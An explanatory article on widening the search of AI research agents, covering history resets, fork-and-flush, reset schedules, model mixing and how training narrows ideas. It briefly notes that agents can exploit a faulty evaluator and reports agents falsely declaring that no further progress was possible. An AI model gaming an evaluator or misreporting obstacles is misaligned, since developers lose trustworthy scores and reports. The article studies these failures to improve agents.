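How often AI fails is unknown. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI, apparently the article's author, guesses that OpenAI's model solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company tried it on. A company that tries 1,000 problems and solves 3% of them has 30 results, even if it makes only one narrow attempt at each. Trying many problems is a different kind of breadth from trying many approaches to one problem.

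The known costs don't settle the matter either. According to a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open problems cost roughly $2,000. An average of $200 per problem suggests the solutions did not need enormous searches, but the statement is unclear about whether the figure includes attempts at problems the model failed to solve.

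Gideoni and colleagues also point out that a discovery doesn't prove that the search method behind it was good. They cite a later study in which a very simple code-evolution system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems. Better models could explain much of the progress in mathematics. To isolate the effect of breadth, one would have to give the same model the same problems and the same budget twice, once for many short independent attempts and once for a few long ones.

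### When more exploration is worth the cost

Exploring is worthwhile if it promises a larger gain than spending the same tests on refinement. The agent keeps its best program in any case, so a failed attempt costs only the tests it uses:

expected gain from a new approach = p·g

Here p is the chance that the new approach ends up better than the current best, and g is the average gain when it does.

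Suppose an agent on the circle task is stuck at 2.60 and gained 0.001 from its last 20 tests. At that rate, 30 more tests of refinement would add 0.0015. Two of eight earlier runs reached 2.63 within their first 30 tests, so a fresh start has about a 25% chance (p) of gaining 0.03 (g). Its expected gain is 0.0075, five times that of refinement. The two options would be equal if p were 5%. With only ten tests left, refinement would be the better choice, because a new approach would not have time to develop.

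Two successes in eight runs are a rough basis for estimating p, so it helps to check for other explanations before spending much on exploration:

1. **Look for room to improve.** Compare the score with the best known result and with a few separate runs. If they all agree to within the evaluator's noise, a broader search with the same model has little visible potential.
2. **Test the best programs on new data.** If the agent's own score rises while the score on new data falls, repair the evaluator first. A broader search would also find more ways to exploit a faulty test.
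3. **Tune the best program briefly.** A jump in the score means that the agent had a good structure with poor settings, and that it may have rejected other structures for the same reason.
4. **Compare recent candidates with independent samples from the model.** If the recent ones are much less varied and the score is flat, the search has narrowed and fresh drafts are a sensible remedy. If both are equally narrow, change the prompt, the operators or the model before paying for more attempts.
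5. **Read the failures.** Repeated crashes or timeouts with one method, as with T5, justify trying another method even early in a run.

The case for a broader search is strongest when separate runs with other methods have scored higher, the agent's recent candidates have become similar, and tuning no longer helps. A flat score alone is not enough to justify broadening the search, and neither is a low diversity score while the agent is still improving on new data.

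If the agent seems to need more exploration, a small trial can confirm it. The trial starts with copies of the agent saved at the plateau. Some continue as before, while others get the same number of tests to develop new approaches. Each new approach should get several rounds of repair and tuning before the comparison. The trial needs enough repeats to detect the smallest gain that would make a broader search worthwhile. In FML-bench, even three rounds on each of 18 tasks could not reliably distinguish two agents whose averages differed by less than about 0.03.

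## Clearing an agent's history when its search narrows

A developer can restart a stalled agent from its best work with its history cleared. Many agents work in one long session that holds their earlier attempts, results and reasoning, and the model rereads this history before every new proposal. In 2026, several research groups found that agents propose smaller changes as the history grows, and that clearing it often ends the stall. Their methods differ mainly in how much of the history they clear.

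### How a search narrows within one session

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tracked the size of agents' edits on AHC014, an AtCoder problem about drawing rectangles on a grid. Early in a run, a typical edit changed about 100 lines. By the time a single agent had spent four dollars on model use, it was changing only a few lines at a time, and its reasoning per proposal had fallen to a third or less of the initial level.

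On another task, the agent often stopped proposing anything. The task was to write a small program, called a kernel, that runs in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. In three runs of a single agent, 532 of 763 turns produced no candidate, and these turns used 66% of the money spent on the model. In all but one of these turns, the agent read at most one file, changed nothing and declared a plateau. One agent stuck at 1,710 cycles wrote "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration", and 164 of its remaining 201 turns ended the same way. Yet it later reached 1,644 cycles, and a team of agents using the same model reached 1,077.

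Agents can also have new ideas and not test them. In one session, the agent went 11 turns without submitting a candidate while it worked out a new way to select values from a tree. It first rejected the idea because of a mistaken efficiency comparison. It later corrected the mistake but still didn't write the code because the change seemed too complex and risky. Diversity measures computed from candidates don't include these turns, so a trace should also record turns that end without a candidate.

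Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, found the same kind of idling in CORAL, whose agents keep long-running sessions. In one run on a GPU task, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, the agents used no tools, so they neither edited nor tested any code. CORAL restarted its agents, but each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

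Edits might shrink even if the agent remembered nothing, because a good program needs fewer changes than a poor one. Shrinking edits therefore don't prove that the agent's history is the cause. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing agents with and without their history at the same point in a search.

### Continuing or forgetting from the same stalled state

Tan and colleagues made this comparison on AHC014 with a single agent, four separate agents, and a team of four that could read one another's programs. Each agent first made 30 proposals, by which point progress had stalled. For the next 30, the agents either continued as before or "forgot", meaning that the researchers deleted the conversations and every candidate except the best one, then started new agents from that program. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three repeats.

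| Setup | Gain from continuing | Gain from forgetting | Cost of continuing | Cost of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% ± 0.2 | 4.5% ± 2.1 | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% ± 1.5 | 7.0% ± 3.3 | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% ± 1.3 | 9.2% ± 6.9 | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Agents whose history was cleared improved more in every setup and cost little more than half as much. In the first ten proposals after the split, their median edit was 40 lines, compared with 6 for agents that kept their history, and they wrote about three times as much reasoning. Both groups were at the same stage of the search, so the edits were not small just because the program was mature.

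The evidence comes from one task and one stalled state per setup. For the team, the difference of 7.8 percentage points is only about twice its standard error. Clearing the history also moved all four team members to the best program any of them had found, which could help by itself, so the single agent is the cleanest comparison. The test removed the conversation and the older candidates together, so it doesn't show which of them was holding the agents back.

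Clearing the history lowers the cost because the model rereads less text. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens to a conversation, the model reads about 10 million tokens over a session of 100 turns, but only about 2.6 million over four sessions of 25 turns each. The cost falls by a smaller proportion than the token count because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed.

### A team that forgets three times

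In the full method, four agents work on the same problem in separate sessions. Before each proposal, an agent can read the others' programs and scores, but the agents don't message one another. Three times during the run, the system deletes all sessions and all candidate programs except the team's best. Four new agents then start from that program with the original instructions.

Tan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every setup had the same budget of $40 per run for the kernel task and $20 per run for the others. The table shows the average final result of three runs.

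| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHC014, thousands of points (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Kernel, clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle, score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Language-model training, error (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

The team did best on all four tasks, but this comparison mixes the effects of forgetting and communication, because the separate agents had neither. On the grid puzzle, the team was 13% ahead of the separate agents before it first forgot anything, and it finished 15% ahead. Communication may therefore explain most of its lead there. On AHC014, the team was slightly behind before it first forgot anything and finished 14% ahead, which is better evidence that forgetting helped.

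Later resets helped less. On AHC014, the team's best score rose by 11.2% in the round after the first reset, 4.8% after the second and 1.7% after the third. Across all tasks, 32 of 36 resets led to a new record in the following round, but agents that continued without a reset also found improvements, so this figure alone is weak evidence that resets help.

One of the kernel runs shows why a new session needs time to develop an idea. Before the first reset, the team's latest improvements had only lowered its best result from 1,212 to 1,201 cycles. One of the new agents then tried a very different way of reading values from the tree. Its first version took 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the starting program. The agent then borrowed a technique from another agent's program and reached 1,136 cycles.

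### Fork-and-flush

Fork-and-flush, the method of Cai and colleagues, deletes the conversation but keeps the workspace, the folder with all the files the agent has written. "Flushing" means clearing the conversation, and "forking" means copying the workspace to several agents that continue separately. The standard schedule has five steps:

1. Four agents start with empty workspaces, and each gets about 6% of the run's budget.
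2. The system keeps the agent with the highest score and discards the other three. The winner continues alone until the run has used 33% of its budget.
3. The system copies the winner's workspace to four new agents with empty conversations, and each gets about 6% of the budget.
4. The best of these continues alone until the run has used 66% of its budget.
5. The system repeats the fork, and the new winner uses the rest of the budget.

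Discarded branches use about 54% of the budget, since each of the three rounds drops three branches that have used 6% each. That leaves less than half for the line of work that produces the final program, so the method helps only if choosing among branches improves the program more than spending that 54% on further refinement would.

Cai and colleagues compared fork-and-flush with a single run and with the best of four separate runs on 13 tasks, with equal budgets of roughly $60 to $1,000 per run. They rescaled each task's scores so that the worst run counted as 0 and the best as 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, a single run 0.47, and the best of four 0.54. Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks.

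The rescaling makes the size of the advantage hard to interpret. On a task about placing relay stations, fork-and-flush raised the average from 72.59 to 72.81. On the task of ordering 1,000 elements, it doubled the average from 24.6 to 49.5. Because all the runs on the first task scored almost the same, its tiny gain can count as much as the doubling after rescaling. The result on 12 of 13 tasks is better evidence that the method helps broadly.

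### What forking and flushing each contribute

Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on 11 tasks. The table shows the rescaled average and the original scores for five of the tasks.

| Task | Single run | Flushing only | Forking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tasks, rescaled | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Polyomino packing | 88.6 | 85.9 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| AHC014 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 57.5 |
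| p150 (AtCoder) | 123.5 | 160.8 | 128.6 | 129.7 |
| Ordering 1,000 elements | 24.6 | 40.7 | 30.1 | 49.5 |
| LWE-rec (code-breaking) | 155.3 | 148.4 | 147.0 | 144.6 |

Flushing alone is risky. It did worse than a single uninterrupted run on five of the 11 tasks, but far better than every other version on p150. One task can shift the average across 11 tasks by up to 0.09, so p150 may account for much of flushing's overall gain of 0.10. Forking reduces the risk because the system can discard new agents that do badly. On AHC014, neither flushing nor forking made much difference alone, but together they more than doubled the score, though results on that task varied widely between runs.

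In one polyomino run, an agent with a cleared history left its idea basin, the region of similar programs where a run tends to stay. At 71% of the budget, four new agents received the same workspace. Three stayed close to the old program. The fourth moved to a different region with its first submission, won the round and finished with a score of 93.9. The median score for single runs was 84.6, although the best single run scored slightly above 93.9.

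Clearing the conversation therefore doesn't guarantee a new approach, probably because the files also steer the agent towards the existing one. In some other runs, the score improved even though all the branches stayed in the old region, so a reset can help through better refinement as well as broader search.

Simply asking an agent for a new approach had no measurable effect on whether its branch won. In each later round, Cai and colleagues told two of the four agents to choose a different approach and accept worse results at first. One of these two won 81 of 178 rounds (46%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. The win rate doesn't show whether those agents tried more varied methods.

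### A task where a single long run did best

LWE-rec was the only exception among the 13 tasks. The agent has to find the secret numbers in 200 encryption-like puzzles, and its score is how many puzzles it solves. Single runs solved an average of 155.3, compared with 144.6 for fork-and-flush and 141.1 for the best of four.

A likely reason is that the score adds up many separate successes. If two branches each solve ten different new puzzles, the system keeps one branch and loses the other's ten solutions. This can't explain why flushing alone also did worse than a single run, since flushing discards no branches. The agent may instead have lost knowledge that was only in its conversation.

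Clearing conversations does not necessarily hurt performance on such tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that starts a new session for every attempt on a very similar task from the same benchmark. It scored 59.5, against 58.0 for the next best system and 38.0 for CORAL, which uses long sessions. They ran each system only once, so the gap of 1.5 between the top two could easily be chance.

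### PACEvolve and failed attempts in the prompt

Agents without long conversations can have the same problem if their prompts include summaries of past experiments. Most experiments fail, so the prompt soon contains mostly failures, and the model keeps returning to flawed ideas or proposing small variations on them. In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this context pollution. They saw it in symbolic regression, where the agent has to find a formula that fits a dataset. Runs that didn't find a good formula early rarely found one later.

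The PACEvolve agent keeps in its prompt up to five ideas, such as adding momentum to an optimizer, and up to 20 experiments for each. When an idea has more than 20 experiments, the model condenses them into a short summary. When there are more than five ideas, the model drops the least promising. A permanent log of rejected ideas and experiments helps the agent avoid trying them again.

The agent also goes back to an earlier state when progress stalls. It computes R, the share of the remaining distance to a target score that the latest step has closed, and updates a running average:

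m = 0.85 · previous m + 0.15 · R

R is 0 if the step sets no record. When m falls below 0.001, the agent can return to an earlier state, usually one near the start, and discard everything after it. In versions with several islands, the agent may instead combine its work with another island's.

Suppose m is close to zero and a new record closes 10% of the remaining distance. Then m rises to about 0.015 and takes 17 steps without another record to fall below 0.001. A record that closes only 0.5% of the distance adds 0.00075 to m, so an occasional tiny gain does not delay the reset. The rule needs a target score, which the developer may have to guess for an open problem.

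In ten runs of 1,000 steps each, PACEvolve's typical error was about a third of OpenEvolve's. Yan and colleagues also added the components one at a time. Limiting the prompt improved the average and the best runs, but the worst runs stayed stuck. The agent removes poor ideas from its prompt but never its best one, even if that idea is a local optimum. Then letting the agent go back to an earlier state fixed the worst runs but made the best ones slightly worse.

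This points to a weakness in forgetting and fork-and-flush, which both restart from the best program so far. If that program is a local optimum, the new agents start in the same place as the old ones. They may escape by making larger changes, but starting some of them from an early or empty program is a more direct fix.

### How much history to keep

The methods differ in what a new agent receives:

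| Method | What the new agent receives | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | The best program and its score | Records of failures, unfinished alternatives and testing tools |
| Fork-and-flush | All files in the workspace | Reasoning that the old agent did not write down |
| PACEvolve, after going back | An earlier program and its history | Recent progress |
| Stateless agents | Results selected for its current job | Details that the selection leaves out |

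Tan and colleagues keep only the best program, because it usually contains most of the useful ideas found so far, while Cai and colleagues keep everything except the conversation. Neither group tested the other's rule, so there is no direct evidence about which is better.

The best program can lack useful ideas from earlier attempts. Zhang and colleagues describe a CORAL run in which one agent raised the score by adding several text-formatting functions to a compiler. A program from a different lineage, without those functions, later became the highest scorer. After another 33 attempts, an agent found an old note about the functions, added them to the leading program and raised the score from 88.46 to 89.01. A reset that kept only the best program would have deleted that note.

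An agent does not need to see everything the system has stored. In Zhang and colleagues' system, no agent carries a conversation from one task to the next. An Advisor agent reads a summary of all results and assigns an experiment to each of three Workers. A Worker sees only its assignment, its current program and feedback on its last attempt. On the kernel task, the system averaged 1,112 cycles over three runs, compared with 1,276 for the best of the three other systems.

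Clearing conversations can't fully explain that result. EvoX, another of the systems, also started a new agent for each program, and it averaged 1,343 cycles, about the same as CORAL's 1,350 with long sessions. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version of their own system that kept its conversations, but they did test one in which the Workers could read the full record and one another's programs. It finished at 1,336 cycles, 224 worse than the normal system. This was only one run, but it suggests that a system can store a complete record and still show each agent only a small part of it.

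The form of the record also affects results. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to fit an agent's history into a prompt of 32,000 tokens. Over a baseline that dropped the oldest attempts, a running summary of older attempts improved results by only 0.3% on average. A short digest of every attempt, with the option to open any of them in full, improved results by 8.6% and did best with all three models on both benchmarks.

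These results do not necessarily contradict the case for forgetting, because Tam and colleagues did not test a restart from the best program alone. Their baseline still showed the agent its most recent attempts in full. Both studies are compatible with the idea that a brief record of what was tried helps an agent, while a long conversation full of its own conclusions holds it back.

A system can also keep the history in a database, without putting it all in the prompt. In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela et al., 2026), an agent records its lessons before its session ends, including lessons from experiments that never became candidates. The next agent starts with an empty conversation but can search the database for information such as the best program based on each idea.

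### Choosing when to reset

Waiting for a plateau before resetting the agent worked badly for Cai and colleagues. In an early version of fork-and-flush, 15 of 25 runs used up their budgets before the plateau rule triggered a reset. Tiny improvements kept restarting the plateau timer, even when the agent was only refining one idea. In small trials on six tasks, one reset at 50% of the budget and two resets, at 33% and 66%, each beat single runs on every task. Neither schedule was clearly better.

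*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise way to choose the length of a session. It compares extending a session with the simplest alternative, starting more runs. If one group has ten times as many independent runs as another, the odds that it contains the best run are ten to one. On the Elo rating scale, best known from chess, those odds correspond to a 400-point lead. A session is therefore worth extending while it gains more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Below that rate, starting new sessions is a better use of the tokens.

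For the Kimi K2.7 model on polyomino packing, the gain fell below this rate at 38 million tokens, so the rule gives three sessions for a budget of 100 million. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, and they beat ten short sessions by 355 points. Very short sessions can therefore be as wasteful as very long ones. The sessions in this test all started from scratch, so the best interval between resets may be different. The turning point also has to be measured for each task, because the average for a whole benchmark did not predict it.

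Liu and colleagues suggest that progress slows in long sessions because an early choice confines the agent to one region. If scores in that region follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of T attempts is about μ + σ·√(2 ln T). Doubling the attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 then raises the best score by only about 0.18σ, so a session in a better region could gain much more. This hypothesis is about agents and does not apply to all searchers, since the strongest human contestants in the same study kept improving for days while remembering their earlier work.

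A fixed schedule with two or three resets is a reasonable default. An earlier reset makes sense if an agent goes several turns without testing anything, or if its edits shrink to a few lines while its score is flat. An agent's claim that no further progress is possible is a good reason to start a new session rather than end the run. If the agent is steadily solving separate parts of a task, as in LWE-rec, the developer should let it continue without a reset.

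According to *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a coding agent fell into idle loops after a few hours even though its software automatically summarised the conversation. Hourly resets helped, and the software prompted the agent to update its notes five minutes before each one.

Those notes should pass on evidence rather than the old agent's verdict on what is possible. A useful handover contains:

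- a protected copy of the best program, so that no script can overwrite it
- a line for each past attempt with its method and score, and whether the idea did poorly in a valid test or the program merely crashed
- any working test tools.

The developer can archive everything else outside the workspace. If the budget allows four branches, two could start with the whole workspace, one with only the best program, and one with an empty folder. Comparing the branches over several resets would show how much history helps on that task.

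### Checking that a reset widened the search

The most reliable check is again to run copies of the stalled agent and reset only some of them. Each copy should get the same amount of money, because comparing equal numbers of proposals would hide the savings from shorter conversations.

Labeling each candidate's method and computing the effective number of method families measures the difference better than edit size does, since a new agent can rewrite 40 lines and still use the old method. Suppose an agent on the circle task is stuck at 2.60. Of the next 20 candidates from the copies that continue without a reset, 19 adjust the same grid and one uses a numerical optimizer, so the effective number is about 1.2. A reset widens the search to an effective number of about 2.6, with 12 candidates using the grid, five using an optimizer and three using random placement.

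If the score is still 2.60, the new methods may just need tuning. If the score rises but the effective number stays near 1.2, the reset has helped the agent refine its old method. That is still a gain, but another reset of the same kind may not produce new ideas, so the next one should include a branch in which the agent is never shown the current best program.

Another useful check is how many of the new candidates repeat experiments from before the reset. If many do, the new agent needs a better record of past attempts. The checks should cover both the beginning and the end of each new session, because Tan and colleagues found that edits and reasoning shrank again after every reset.

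## Changing the model, the reward or the selection rule

Clearing an agent's history helps only if the history was narrowing its search. A new session may produce the same few ideas if the language model rarely proposes others, if its training rewarded safe ideas, or if the agent keeps building on the same high-scoring programs. Developers can test for each of these causes separately.

### Similar answers from one model and from many

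Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers compared the embeddings of the answers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote the same motto word for word. The researchers warn that combining different models may add little variety if the models had similar training.

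A similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of repeated ideas than it seems, because two answers to the same request always share a topic and usually a length and tone. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, had a language model label the main idea of each answer, then looked only at pairs with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. The share was 32% when the researchers used clusters of embeddings instead of labels. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models therefore repeat ideas, but a good part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

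The labels also show that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time, from 15 models, compared time to a river. Some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number of comparisons was just 1.86.

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, though, and neither study compares the models' answers with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. The models' answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested. Models may be similarly narrow on one research task and fairly broad on another, so general results like these can't replace independent samples on the agent's own task.

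### What exploration games show about older and newer models

A model may know many options and still be bad at choosing which to try. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* using Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones. The game's 720 elements can be paired in 259,560 ways, but only 3,452 of those combinations produce anything.

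| Player | Average number of elements found in 500 attempts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The researchers distinguished two reasons for choosing an element. One is uncertainty, which they calculated as √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number of times the player has used the element. This is much like the bonus in the upper-confidence rule. The other is empowerment, which measures how many further discoveries an element makes possible. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one.

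People considered both, but the models that did worse than people gave almost no weight to empowerment. Raising the sampling temperature made them try more unused elements without making them choose more useful ones. A research agent with the same habit would test one untried setting after another and neglect work that makes many later experiments possible, such as writing a fast numerical optimizer for the circle task.

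Pan and colleagues looked for an explanation inside Llama 3.1 70B, which processes text through a sequence of layers. They found the strongest signals of uncertainty and of the final choice in the first two layers, but the strongest signal of empowerment in layer 72. They suggest that the model makes its choice before it has worked out which element is most useful. Disabling the unit most closely related to empowerment reduced choices based on it, which supports the claim that the model uses this information. But this result doesn't show that the timing causes the poor exploration, and the researchers say the underlying cause remains unclear.

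The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, found far more elements than people did, so the paper's title describes older models better than current ones. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025), from the same period, found that only three of the tested models, including the early reasoning model o1-mini, explored better than random choice.

Strong recent models can also keep track of what they have tried. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models text versions of experiments designed for rodents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.7%, compared with a rodent average of 78.9%. In one of the experiments, the radial arm maze, an animal has to collect food from several arms without re-entering those it has emptied. Opus 4.7 solved every trial of this maze, while the best open-weight model solved 10%.

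Models may still explore little when nobody asks them to. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues let 175 people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose freely among six potions and try to work out the recipes. People gradually learned to make a range of potions, and their choices varied from person to person. Most of the models either kept making a potion they had already solved or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model varied little. Step-by-step reasoning and a prompt describing the human participants helped only slightly.

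Nobody had told the models to learn all six recipes, so repeating a success was reasonable. A research agent has more reason to try something new, because it has a score to improve. But *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found a similar pattern in current coding agents working on scientific machine-learning tasks. The agents had varied ideas in the early rounds, but once something worked well, they turned to exhaustive searches over settings and to combining existing models.

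### Mixing models

Using several models widens a search only if they tend to try different approaches, which a developer can check by comparing independent samples from each model. Suppose model A writes a grid program for the circle task 70% of the time and a numerical optimizer 30% of the time, which gives an effective number of 1.84 families. If model B uses the same approaches in the same proportions, an equal mix of the two models also has an effective number of 1.84. If model B instead uses random placement 70% of the time and an optimizer 30% of the time, its own effective number is still 1.84, but the mix has 2.99.

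Models can differ in how they do research. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models search for better ways to train a small language model to solve mathematics problems. Changes to settings alone made up 41% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas, compared with 5% of GPT-5's and 4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. A developer whose agent mostly tunes settings could therefore try another model before redesigning the search. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best solution on this task, with an accuracy of 69.4%, so a model that tunes settings less often doesn't necessarily produce a better result.

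Some ideas can also fail because a different model implements them. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran and returned a valid result when it implemented them itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. On a second task, speeding up the training of a language model, the share fell from 90% to 78%. If complex ideas fail most often, a mixed team may test a much narrower range of methods than it proposes.

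*Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) nevertheless divides the work between two models, because choosing a research direction and writing correct code require different abilities. One model picks a past experiment and a new hypothesis, and the other writes the code. A developer who copies this design should count how many ideas of each kind still run once the second model has coded them.

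Mixing models also worked poorly in Ann and colleagues' team experiments, where solutions from debates between different models varied no more than repeated samples from a single model. The most promising use of several models is probably to have them write separate first drafts, provided that their samples show different tendencies.

### Asking for a new approach

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording the prompt is enough to make models' responses more varied. They compared a plain request for a metaphor with five other versions across 12 topics and 15 models. One version asked the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

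With the poet prompt, the embeddings of the answers varied in far more directions, and the pool's effective rank, a measure related to the effective dimension, rose from 44 to 120. But the effective number of labelled ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could easily be chance. The version that told the model to avoid the usual answer reached 3.97. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The labelling model could not classify 39% to 45% of the answers to the strongest prompts, compared with 20% before, so the true number of ideas is uncertain.

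These results agree with the fork-and-flush experiment, in which Cai and colleagues told some agents to choose a different approach, and those agents won no more often than the others. Telling an agent to be original can change the wording of its proposal without changing the method.

Requiring more time for exploration may not be enough either. In pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents often committed to an approach too early, so the researchers set a minimum time for early exploration. In the two case studies that followed, the agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

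A more direct approach is to stop the agent from always taking the model's top suggestion. In ARTS, the model lists several possible next steps with a probability for each, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. Suppose the model gives a new method for the circle task a probability of 10% at every step. An agent that always takes the top suggestion never tries that method, but with random draws the chance of trying it at least once in 20 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Random draws can only help with methods that the model puts on its list.

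### How training can raise the average idea but not the best one

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. To apply it to research, Si and colleagues built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment on GPUs and returns the result. They then trained the open model Qwen3-30B on the results of its own ideas, giving a score of zero to any idea that failed to run.

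| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, mathematics task | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| Average score, language-model task | 0.194 | 0.246 |
| Ideas of the two most common kinds, language-model task | 51 of 128 | 119 of 128 |

The score in the second row is 1 divided by the prediction error. Training lasted 40 rounds on the mathematics task and 68 on the language-model task. On both tasks the average idea improved, but the best idea in each round showed no clear upward trend. By the end, 93% of the ideas on the language-model task either replaced one normalisation method with another or averaged several saved versions of the model. Both changes are easy to implement and reliably earn some reward.

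Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.50. A bold idea fails and scores 0 in 60% of cases, scores 0.45 in 39%, and scores 0.65 in the remaining 1%, so its average is only about 0.18. The training algorithm compares each idea's score with its group's average, so it makes safe ideas more common and bold ones rarer.

If half the ideas in a group of 256 are bold, the average score is 0.34, and the chance that at least one idea reaches 0.65 is 72%. If training reduces the share of bold ideas to 5%, the average rises to 0.48, but the chance of reaching 0.65 falls to 12%. By then, even a bold idea that works and scores 0.45 is below average, so training discourages it too. A research agent needs one excellent result, and this kind of training makes such a result less likely.

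Much of the measured gain may have come from fewer failures. The starting program already had an accuracy of 48%, so an average of 25.3% must include many zeros. If working ideas averaged 45% accuracy throughout, a rise in their share from 56% to 76% would explain the whole improvement on the mathematics task. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning failed more often, and that the model's reasoning became shorter during training.

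A developer can detect this problem by recording, for each round, the average score, the best score, the share of ideas that run, and the share that belong to the largest family of ideas. If the average rises while the best score stays flat and the largest family's share grows, the reward is favouring safe ideas. Tree searches that rank branches by their average result have a related weakness, because a branch with one excellent candidate and nine crashes ranks low. Ranking branches by their best candidate avoids this, but gives more weight to lucky scores.

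Si and colleagues tried three remedies. They showed the model ideas from earlier rounds, rewarded length, and penalized ideas that resembled one another. None brought a clear gain in the first rounds, and the researchers stopped the trials early. The remedies might have worked with more time or other settings, so this is only weak evidence against them.

### A schedule that moves from exploring to exploiting

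The same study also tested an evolutionary search that leaves the model itself unchanged. The first round consists entirely of new ideas. After that, the system divides each round into two parts:

- For exploitation, the prompt contains earlier ideas that beat the starting program, and the model combines their strengths in new variants.
- For exploration, the prompt contains a random selection of earlier ideas, and the model has to propose something completely different.

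Exploitation and exploration each start with 50% of the ideas, and exploration's share falls from round to round. With 80 ideas per round, the system would first request 40 variants and 40 new ideas. At a later split of 80% to 20%, it would request 64 variants and 16 new ideas.

Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best solution by students who had the same problem as a course assignment. On the language-model task, the search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution takes only 2.1 minutes. With GPT-5 on this task, the search clearly beat generating ideas independently with the same number of attempts.

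This last comparison is evidence that learning from earlier results helps. It doesn't show that the schedule was important, because independent sampling lacks both the schedule and the feedback. Testing the schedule would require a search with a constant 50-50 split. The study also can't show that evolution is better than reinforcement learning, because the evolutionary runs used Claude and GPT-5, while the training runs used the smaller Qwen3-30B.

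Reducing exploration over time can be a drawback if the search gets stuck early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found its best solution to the mathematics task in the third round, after which the schedule kept shifting attempts towards variants of known ideas. Zou and colleagues' agent, AdaptiveSearch, instead broadens its search when progress stalls. A combined rule could reduce exploration while the best score is rising and restore the 50-50 split after several rounds without a new best score. Nobody has compared these options under equal conditions.

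### When the agent's own output lowers its chances

Training may have an advantage on tasks where the model lacks specialised knowledge. In *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents*, Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied two such tasks: writing fast GPU programs, and designing learning-rate schedules for software that places components on a computer chip. With the small model Qwen3-8B, both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve did worse than the model's direct answers and hardly improved during the search. Lu and colleagues call this in-context evolutionary stagnation.

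They explain it with Bayes' rule. Let A* be the best program and let "history" stand for the earlier outputs in the prompt:

P(A* | task, history) / P(A* | task) = P(history | task, A*) / P(history | task)

The left side shows how the history changes the model's chance of writing the best program. Suppose the model often claims, wrongly, that large steps always fail. The claim appears in 60% of its outputs on the task, but in only 6% of those that contain the best program, which uses large steps. Once the claim is in the prompt, the model is ten times less likely to write that program. It will probably write something that fits the claim, and the agent may add that output to the next prompt as well.

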